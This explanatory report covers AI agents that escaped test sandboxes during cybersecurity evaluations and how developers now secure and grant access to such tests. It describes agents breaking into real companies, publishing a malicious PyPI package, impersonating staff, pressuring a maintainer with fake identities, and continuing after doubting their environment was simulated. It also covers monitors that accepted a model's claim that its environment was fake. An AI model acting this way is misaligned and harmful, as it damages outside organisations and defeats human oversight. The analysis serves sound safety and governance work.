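OpenAI's announcement led other companies to search their own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. All six took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

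In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. The model took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

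Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but developers run these tests so often that even this low rate produces several break-ins. The two organisations that Anthropic was first able to reach hadn't noticed theirs. Anthropic's search also missed some records. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

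Meta's case had the same source. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model Muse Spark internet access, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a list of such incidents. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's systems. OpenAI also reported an attack on a real website during one of Irregular's tests. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. Google had known since July but said it had seen no need to tell the public, because the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

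Counting each of these disclosures as a separate failure overstates the total. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces its other customers' disclosures to the scenario behind Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident. Its staff had invented a company name and failed to notice that it matched a real web address. One faulty exercise sold to several developers could therefore send several companies' models against the same victim. Anthropic's other incidents came from different scenarios, which Irregular had also built.

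The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is less serious and less well documented. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing the model and reported that it had got around a sandbox and reached the internet. Moonshot did not immediately comment, according to Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes how the model reached GitHub and how the report led to a dispute over whether to blame the model or the sandbox. OODA Loop reports that the sandbox was badly configured. An OECD incident entry, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), records no direct harm. Because Kimi K3's weights are public, anyone can run the model without Moonshot's supervision.

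In October 2026, agents in an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs targeted Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three incidents in which the agents probed its site and impersonated staff, without accessing private data. The evaluation was testing alignment, so the danger isn't limited to tests that ask a model to hack.

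### Whether misconfiguration explains the cases

Testers cannot prevent every case by checking their settings, as UK AISI's experience shows most clearly. In July it ran two hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it had turned off the developers' hacking filters. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations.

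The worst incident was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. An agent running on Mythos 5 created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. On 28 July, three days after the activity began, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut the runs down within an hour.

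| Case | How the agents reached the internet | Does misconfiguration explain their access? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | They exploited unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use | No, though sharing the service was a weak design |
| Anthropic, Meta and others using Irregular | Irregular's environment had an open connection that the developers didn't know about | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | The model used a gap in the sandbox's settings | Largely |
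| UK AISI | The testers allowed it | No |

Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same open connection in UK AISI's tests but did not behave alike, so access doesn't explain why the agents attacked. Nine of the ten problem runs involved Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model (21%), and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 (3%). These runs were not fully independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. UK AISI found that errors in some prompts had made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. In other runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

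In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. In a later alignment assessment, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model favours evidence that lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing its task.

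The main evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed what they saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often after it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that had stopped by itself may have done so by chance, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran the same situation.

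Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been sealed as planned. Both explanations can be true, because the models carried out the attacks through an open connection. None of the models in these incidents was helpful-only. They kept their safety training and lacked only the outer filters and monitoring, so a tester can't assume that a model with its refusals intact will respect the limits of an exercise.

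Irregular instead concludes that the incident in its shared scenario reveals little about any particular model, because the real company had weak security and most leading models could have broken in. That is a fair point about the models' ability, but it doesn't explain why only a minority of runs ended in an attack.

Some precautions take little effort. Anthropic's prompts never specified which systems were in scope, and the company thinks that specifying them might have prevented the incidents. Irregular intends to recheck its fictional names before each run, since someone can register a matching web address at any time. It could also use addresses ending in ".test", which the internet's naming rules reserve for testing, although a model might then recognise the exercise as artificial.

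### OpenAI's new controls

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment and is rebuilding its sandboxes on the assumption that agents will break some part of them. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines, which act as separate computers and shield the real machine they run on. Each sandbox has its own network controls, and a second, independent set covers the whole group of computers. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop an agent that takes over a machine from changing its own network limits, and is isolating or replacing the services that agents share.

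In a hypothetical example, two barriers each let through one attempt in 20. If they fail independently, one attempt in 400 gets past both, so 1,200 agents trying once each would produce about 3 escapes. If the same flaw opens both barriers, there would be about 60. Even three is too many if the first agent out can tell the rest how it escaped, so the sandbox also has to keep agents from communicating, and someone has to monitor them.

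OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers other tool use. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

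This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. An hour would have been soon enough in July, since the agents took up to 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had already received warnings in May, June and early July.

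False alarms will make the rule hard to follow. In a hacking test, almost everything an agent does looks like an attack, and Irregular found that most existing monitors flag permitted actions too. Irregular estimates that real incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If a monitor caught every real incident and wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs, 10,000 runs would produce, on average, about 100 false alarms and fewer than one real one. Investigating the false alarms at half an hour each would take 50 hours. Responders who rarely see a real incident may dismiss alerts too quickly. A monitor configured with the exercise's list of targets should do better than one that looks for hacking in general.

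Stopping a test in July also took longer than one might expect. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test the next day, but shutting down all work with the main model's family took until 23 July, and on 29 July staff shut down one more version that they had missed. The company is developing tools that can halt every run of a given test, agent or type of work at once, and is specifying who may stop a run and who must approve a restart. In early July, that decision went to people who didn't know about the message board.

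These changes have delayed training at OpenAI. The company paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. UK AISI is making similar changes to its tests. It now requires a reason for granting internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

### The limits of containment

OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular all doubt that better security will be enough. Irregular thinks existing safeguards, properly applied, could have prevented most of the incidents so far, but that this may change as models improve. Because a test is meant to measure unknown abilities, its designers can't be sure how strong the sandbox has to be. The agents that escaped in July used flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about.

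The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, also argues that a message could spread between agents like a computer worm. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Agents outside a test share email, documents and chat. A message that takes over one agent and gets it to pass the message on would spread through these channels without any agent having to break out of anything. A sandbox can protect the machine around an agent, but it can't stop the agent from misusing a channel it needs for its work.

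Anthropic concludes that a model should behave acceptably even when other defences fail, and its results suggest that training helps. In a simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls even the lower rate concerning. It can't tell how well that rate predicts behaviour on the real internet, because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

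Monitoring cannot fully make up for what training misses, either. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, would reliably have caught its three main incidents. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written conclusion that the environment was fake. Monitors that judge actions by which systems those actions reach are less likely to make this mistake.

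Better alignment can also conflict with the purpose of these tests, because evaluators want a model that will carry out a dangerous task without refusing but will leave everyone outside the test alone. Developers would have to train refusal and restraint toward outsiders separately, so that they could remove the first and keep the second. Until they can show that this works, the 2023 advice to test alignment before ability is sound for any model that will later run without safeguards. The alignment tests also need a secure sandbox, because agents targeted Epoch AI during one of them.

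## How much access each test needs

A secure sandbox limits what a model can do during a test, but the developer must still decide how much access to give the tester and how closely to guard the model. Biology laboratories have graded their precautions against dangerous microbes for decades, and their system is a useful but limited guide for AI testing.

### Biosafety levels and the select-agent rules

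American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, and each level includes the requirements of those below it. The levels come from CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, an advisory manual first published in 1984. The table draws on Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* and the trade magazine Lab Manager.

| Level | Typical microbes | Rooms and equipment | Training and entry |
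|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well understood and not known to make healthy adults ill consistently | Open bench and a sink | Training in the laboratory's procedures, under a scientist's supervision |
| BSL-2 | A moderate hazard | Safety cabinets for work that could splash or create a mist; self-closing doors | Training in handling disease-causing microbes; restricted entry during work |
| BSL-3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Double doors, air that flows inward and doesn't recirculate, cabinets for all open work | Training for potentially lethal microbes; stricter entry control |
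| BSL-4 | A high risk of life-threatening disease that spreads through the air, or a related microbe whose risk is unknown | Separate building or isolated zone; sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits | Thorough training for extreme hazards; a change of clothes on entry and a shower on leaving |

The biosafety level an experiment needs depends on the work being done as well as the microbe. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a US government guide, says laboratories should assess the risk of each experiment, including the procedures staff will use. For example, staff can run routine HIV tests on patients' samples at BSL-2, but growing or concentrating the virus calls for more protection.

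Background checks and government inspections come from separate rules for select agents, a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins. These rules apply at any biosafety level. The regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, require a laboratory to register before it can hold a select agent. Its certificate covers one site, named agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. A government-approved Responsible Official must have a physical presence at the site and have every registered room inspected each year. Government inspectors can arrive without notice. The laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately, even if it later recovers the material.

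Everyone with access needs government approval after a security risk assessment, which an archived official guide, *Security Risk Assessments*, describes as an FBI check of electronic records. The rules count people as having access if they could get hold of the agent, whether or not they ever do. Requirements increase with the danger:

| | All select agents | Extra for Tier 1, the most dangerous group | Extra for smallpox viruses |
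|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Security risk assessment; approval lasts at most three years | Employer's own suitability check, then continuing monitoring | Top Secret clearance for unescorted access |
| Rooms | Locked storage, away from public areas | Three barriers, intrusion alarms, and responders within 15 minutes or barriers that hold until they arrive | A fourth barrier, cameras, and guards on site at all times |
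| Training | Before entry, with a yearly refresher | Yearly briefing on insider threats | Nothing further |

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

The hazard of an AI test also depends on the procedure. The same model may need light protection when a tester asks it harmless chemistry questions and strict protection when the tester fine-tunes it. Under the select-agent rules, a weakened strain can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if someone restores its virulence. Removing a model's refusals is a similar change, so a developer should protect a helpful-only copy more strictly than the safeguarded product.

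Basic discipline matters in both fields. Lab Manager reports that BSL-3 laboratories fail far more often because of lapses in ordinary practice than because of faults in their specialized engineering. Some causes of the 2026 incidents were also mundane, such as a shared login and an invented company name that nobody had checked.

A scientist with government approval can have it extended for a limited period to visit another registered laboratory. By contrast, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving evaluators access to AI models, so each developer makes its own arrangements.

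The comparison is weaker for theft. A missing vial may leave a gap in the inventory, and laboratories must audit the affected stocks after a theft or when a lead scientist leaves. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Microbes multiply too, but a thief must keep them alive and grow them in a laboratory. Anyone with suitable computers can run stolen weights and send copies to others.

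Physical barriers only have to delay an intruder until help arrives. At 10 gigabits per second, a 1,000 GB model takes about 13 minutes to copy, less than the 15 minutes that the select-agent rules allow responders to arrive. The closest AI equivalent to a barrier is a cap on outgoing data, which can increase the copying time from minutes to months.

Laboratories also usually know roughly what a microbe can do before they choose a biosafety level, whereas an AI developer has to choose protections before it has the test result. A microbe closely related to one that requires BSL-4 stays at that level until there is enough data to confirm or change it, according to Boston University. A developer could likewise start each new model with the controls that its most dangerous predecessor needed, though these may not be enough for a much more capable model.

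The numbering can also mislead, because a higher biosafety level means more protection, whereas a higher AI access level, as researchers have proposed it, means that the tester gets more access to the model. The AI access level doesn't specify how to protect the model.

### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues separate three things evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. A developer can provide a lot of one and little of another.

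The information a developer can share with evaluators covers the training data, the settings of the finished product, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. At one extreme, a developer could share very little, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At the other extreme, a developer could share its full test reports and transcripts, which would let evaluators look for mistakes but could also expose hazardous material.

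The access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine all three. Each includes the access given at the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: answers and written reasoning, helpful-only and earlier versions, filters on or off | Grey-box: also fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling settings and filter responses | White-box: also full access to internal activity and filters, and fine-tuning with the tester's own training objective |
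| Information | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | Also the methods of internal tests and more product settings | Also a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | A model with a significant jump in ability | A step change in ability, a release decision that depends on the test, or cases where privacy tools can make white-box access secure |

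The levels are an interpretation of the EU's Code of Practice, which also suggests the 20 days.

The access levels mostly measure depth of access, so they are a poor guide to the danger of misuse. A helpful-only model is at AL1 and a safeguarded model's token probabilities are at AL2, but the helpful-only model would be far more useful to someone planning an attack. The levels are also imprecise about activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works on an answer. Charnock and colleagues count limited access to activations as grey-box, but their levels don't include activations until AL3. Hurel and colleagues use the same scale but allow selected activations at AL2. Biology laboratories have a similar problem with "BSL-2+", an informal label whose meaning varies between institutions. A testing agreement should therefore list the exact data and permissions as well as the level.

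Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. To estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a black-box tester would have to ask the question about 320 times:

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323

A tester who can see the token probabilities could read the figure from a single response, provided the model answers without reasoning first. But one kind of access can't always make up for the lack of another. Documents are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them, and a backdoor is very hard to find by black-box testing, even with the full training data.

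Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and that no company appeared to have allowed more than 20 working days for testing. They thought AL2 was clearly feasible because existing technical and legal safeguards could probably handle its risks. They relied on public information, so some private arrangements may have given evaluators more access.

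### The RUSI taskforce's matrix

Hurel and colleagues examine the risks of each kind of access. Their RUSI report draws on three online workshops in late 2025 and individual consultations, with 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies, evaluators and governments. It covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government evaluators or models with public weights. Google, which develops closed models, supported the project.

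Its summary mentions six types of access and seven risks, but the matrix has eight of each. The types of access are:

- querying the model;
- reading its internals;
- changing its internals;
- configuration, such as system prompts;
- training data;
- evaluation data and results;
- the tools and software around the model;
- the computers that run it.

The seven risks in the summary are model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. The matrix adds a column for weaponisation, which the report treats as a possible outcome of the others.

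Hurel and colleagues rate a risk as high if the type of access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. They rate it as medium if the access helps significantly, and as low if it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. They based the ratings on research, public incidents and the experts' judgement, and call them indicative. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do, so a medium risk of theft could matter more than a high risk of a jailbreak.

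They draw four conclusions from the matrix:

- Every type of access carries some risk.
- Changing a model's internals is the riskiest, while querying it and seeing evaluation data are the least risky.
- Stolen credentials and accounts left open amplify threats across every type of access.
- Training data and evaluation data help attackers in different ways. Training data can help someone build a similar model, while evaluation data can show where the safeguards are weak. Hurel and colleagues also use this case to illustrate how subjective the ratings are.

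The ratings only partly support this. Changing the internals has four high ratings, more than any other type of access. But querying has one high and four medium ratings, whereas access to tools has one of each, and configuration has no high ratings. The matrix also marks access persistence as not applicable to reading internals, although an account that stays open could let someone keep reading them. The matrix is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking.

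### Three requests

Suppose an outside biology group makes three requests about the same model. The table gives the ratings for the type of access closest to each request.

| Risk | What happens | Questioning a helpful-only model | Fine-tuning | Reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, or imitates the model by distillation | Medium | Medium | High |
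| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about its development to build a similar model | Low | Not applicable | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |
| Jailbreak | Someone gets past the safeguards | High | High | Medium |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to do harm | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material leaks by mistake | Low | Medium | High |
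| Credential compromise | An intruder uses an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the test | Medium | High | Not applicable |

**Questioning a helpful-only model.** The group wants its virologists to question the model for two weeks, which requires AL1 access. The matrix's ratings need adjusting because it doesn't distinguish a helpful-only model from one with safeguards. The high rating for jailbreaks matters less because this version has few refusals to get past. Weaponisation arguably deserves a high rating under the report's definition, because misuse would be much harder with a model that refuses.

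Hurel and colleagues recommend preventing weaponisation by vetting evaluators, limiting their access according to clearance or task, and requiring them to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours. If the developer gave evaluators no access before release, they could test only the public version, and might miss a dangerous ability or find it only after customers had the model.

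**Fine-tuning to draw out an ability.** The group then asks to fine-tune the model on several hundred solved laboratory problems. It would set some aside and test the model on them before and after training it on the rest. A large improvement after only a few examples would suggest that the model already had the ability. A slow, steady improvement might mean that the training was teaching it something new.

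Fine-tuning a model to test it requires AL2 access and brings four high risk ratings. The report's table of controls omits model manipulation, the risk most closely tied to fine-tuning, though it lists sandboxed fine-tuning as a defence against jailbreaks. The developer should also give the testers a separate copy of the model and delete it afterwards, so that a backdoor can't reach the released model. Hurel and colleagues would also limit the time available, restrict access to the parts of the system used to train the model on human feedback, and agree in advance on how to report any weakness. With only AL1 access, the testers could underestimate what someone could get from the model after a little training. That matters most if customers will be able to fine-tune the model or if someone steals the weights.

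**Reading activations.** Finally, the group suspects the model of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It could ask the model harmless questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to fail, and record the activations each time. It would train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart, and then apply the probe to the model's activations during the real test. Charnock and colleagues think such probes may help reveal sandbagging. A positive result wouldn't prove sandbagging, because the probe might have learned to recognise the instruction to fail rather than an intention to fail.

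The high rating for theft covers reading weights as well as activations, so it overstates the danger if the developer runs the probe on its own servers and returns only the results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this kind of indirect access "de facto white-box" if evaluators can run any process they choose. Hurel and colleagues suggest preventing theft and accidental exposure with secure enclaves, reviews of session logs, rules for storing transcripts, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy their data.

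Without the activations, the group would see the low score but might not be able to tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to do better. The group could learn more by changing the activations. Tlaie and Farrell describe steering vectors, which testers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, and concept erasure, which removes a feature to see whether the behaviour depended on it. Both need more than read access, so the developer would have to reassess the request under the stricter ratings for changing internals.

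### The dispute over access and independence

Researchers who want deeper access argue that current outside tests are unreliable. Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope, because the tester sees what the model does but not how it does it. They point out that the EU already requires very large online platforms to undergo audits in which auditors can examine source code. One objection is that the infrastructure for testing AI this way doesn't exist yet. They reply that waiting would let weaker practices become established, and suggest starting with frontier models and high-stakes uses.

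Evaluators also complain that they get too little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new methods or repeat failed tests. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some testers were getting days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model and soon reached its usage limits.

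Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. Testers with time for 100 attempts have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of never seeing it succeed. With 400 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.03%. An attacker can keep trying after the test is over. These figures hold only if the testers have a method that works, which they may need several weeks to develop.

Companies choose whether to give evaluators any access at all. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He thought this dependence led to both short deadlines and limited access. METR acknowledged that a similar concern affected some decisions about its OpenAI report, which suggests that the pressure can influence what evaluators publish.

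Developers reply that each outsider with access is another possible route for thieves, including those working for foreign states. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another without copying a file. Events in 2026 support some of these concerns. Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, and several models attacked real companies from environments that an outside evaluator had built.

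Security is a better reason to limit the depth of access than to limit time. Extending a test from one week to four gives intruders four times as long to steal a login, but the main drawbacks of longer tests that Charnock and colleagues identify are staff time and delayed releases. A developer may also keep changing the model during a longer test, so the version it releases may differ from the one evaluators tested.

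Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. That shows only that companies see a benefit in the access they now give. There is little evidence on either the benefits or the risks of deeper access. Most evidence for white-box testing comes from models with public weights, and little public information exists about leaks through evaluators.

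Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wants outside testing to start during training, since a model can cause harm before its release. Earlier testing would ease the rush before a launch and might catch problems sooner. It would also give outsiders access to unfinished models for longer, so the developer would have to protect more versions.

### Legal protection for testers

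Some researchers test public models without an invitation, using ordinary accounts. They depend less on developers' goodwill, but they may break the terms of service, because a researcher's jailbreak attempt can look the same as a criminal's. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that none of seven leading developers fully protected such work. Their terms exposed researchers to account bans and legal action, and companies had suspended some people who reported flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for better protection.

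Stanford HAI proposed legal safe harbours, modelled on those for people who look for flaws in ordinary software. A developer would promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules, such as by reporting a dangerous jailbreak privately before publishing it. Software researchers also have established rules for disclosing flaws, as well as safeguards from the US Justice Department.

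Criminals could claim to be researchers, so a developer needs some way to tell the two apart. It could ask people to register before testing, or judge them afterwards by what they did with their findings. Registration is safer for the most dangerous subjects, but it gives the developer a chance to turn critics away. An independent body could decide who qualifies instead. In February 2026, OpenAI launched a programme that vets cybersecurity researchers and gives them more permissive models. Hurel and colleagues note that it doesn't extend to other kinds of testing.

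A safe harbour doesn't provide helpful-only models, access before release or a view of the internals, so it can't replace agreements with evaluators. Hurel and colleagues suggest including similar protection in those agreements. But a developer can waive only its own claims, so if a tester's agent breaks into another company's systems, that company can still sue and prosecutors can still bring charges.

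## What developers' security frameworks require for testing

Developers publish general policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, that name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections such a model needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many of them share, including plans to halt development if dangerous abilities arrive before the protections, and an intention to test models at their full ability. Such testing usually requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Yet the frameworks contain few rules for protecting that version, and most of their security provisions concern the theft of weights or the release of a finished product.

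### RAND's five security levels

Developers often state their security goals for model weights using a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND defined each level by the strongest attacker that level should probably stop, and described attackers by the people, time and money they could put into one operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | What meeting it involves |
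|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic precautions, such as passwords and prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | The ordinary good practice of a well-run technology company |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Weights on a few monitored systems, fewer people with access, a programme against insider threats |
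| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | Much stronger isolation, and closer checks on staff, hardware and suppliers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks and hardware designed to keep weights in |

RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that companies would need help from national security agencies to get there.

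The scale measures protection against theft of the weights, which is only one of the risks of testing. Meeting SL4 would not stop an intruder from using a helpful-only model through an evaluator's stolen login. White-box testing affects the security level more directly, because from SL3 upwards a company has to cut the number of people and machines that can reach the weights, and a white-box test adds to both.

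### Three frameworks compared

The table compares three companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger protection? | Help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, possible sabotage by the AI, or automated research | A High or Critical rating in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | A "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research |
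| Does it apply during testing? | No separate rule for tests; risk reports cover released models and some internal ones | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: during development too | Security depends on the model's ability, so it can apply before release |
| Are helpful-only versions covered? | Not by name | OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse, but has no separate security rule for them | No separate rule |
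| What must evaluators do? | Rules on independence, for reviewers of risk reports | No security rules; OpenAI uses outside testers where it finds this warranted and feasible | No security rules; Google decides when to use outside testers |
| Who can approve an exception? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in one case also the board and a trust | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal review councils |

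Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers have roughly SL4 security. Its own, more modest plan for that threshold is to have protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the filters, access controls and security measures it adopted in 2025, and to extend them to more kinds of misuse.

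Anthropic has retreated from its earlier commitments. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying it aimed to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The company now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

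That argument has some force for releases, since a rival's product may cause the same harm anyway. It is weaker for the security of a test, because a thief who steals a helpful-only copy gets something that a rival's safeguarded product doesn't offer. Protecting the copy therefore reduces risk whatever the rival does.

Anthropic's treatment of insiders matters more for testing than its choice of security level. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers its ASL-3 security must stop. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat it was considering required large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing a model. But this reasoning holds only if the thief keeps the copy private. One thief can supply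 large numbers of people by posting the weights online, as someone did with LLaMA.

The current policy does cover insiders at its highest threshold, which a model crosses if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry prevent even malicious employees with the most access, up to the chief executive, from getting significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products, a description that fits helpful-only models. Anthropic's own plan includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models.

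An older version of Anthropic's policy, in effect from October 2024, was more explicit about testing. It required safeguards to survive intensive attacks before general release, but for safety testing, internal use and sufficiently trusted users, it required access controls and monitoring instead. Version 3.4 contains no equivalent sentence.

Anthropic's framework also leaves a gap in reporting. Anthropic publishes a risk report on its public models every three to six months. The report also covers an internal model if that model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, but a greater ability to help with biological weapons is not enough by itself. A helpful-only version that only staff and evaluators use could therefore stay out of the reports until the version with safeguards is released.

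OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models rated High. Models rated Critical also need them during development, which includes testing. OpenAI runs its dangerous-capability tests in settings that should reveal what a determined attacker could get, including with a version of the model that almost never refuses. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet written the security standard for Critical models, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had.

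Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* connects model abilities to RAND's scale most directly. Version 3 recommends SL2 for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, hacking or manipulation, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The SL2 recommendation for weapons applies to models that help groups with low or moderate resources, so it is not necessarily laxer than Anthropic's SL4, which applies to models that let a well-funded team design something new.

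Meta's framework of February 2025 was more specific about who could access a model. Meta would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team, and a critical-risk model to a small number of experts, with protections against theft as far as these were technically feasible and commercially practicable.

### Exceptions

An evaluation often needs an exception, such as disabled filters or a longer-lasting account. None of the three frameworks sets out a procedure for granting one to a tester, so whoever interprets the policy decides.

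At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on development and deployment. The chief executive and this officer jointly approve each risk report. If they want to go ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must approve too. The company can depart from the protections it has described if it tracks noteworthy departures and reports them, generally in the next risk report. If it relaxed a control for a three-week test, the public might learn of it months after the test ended.

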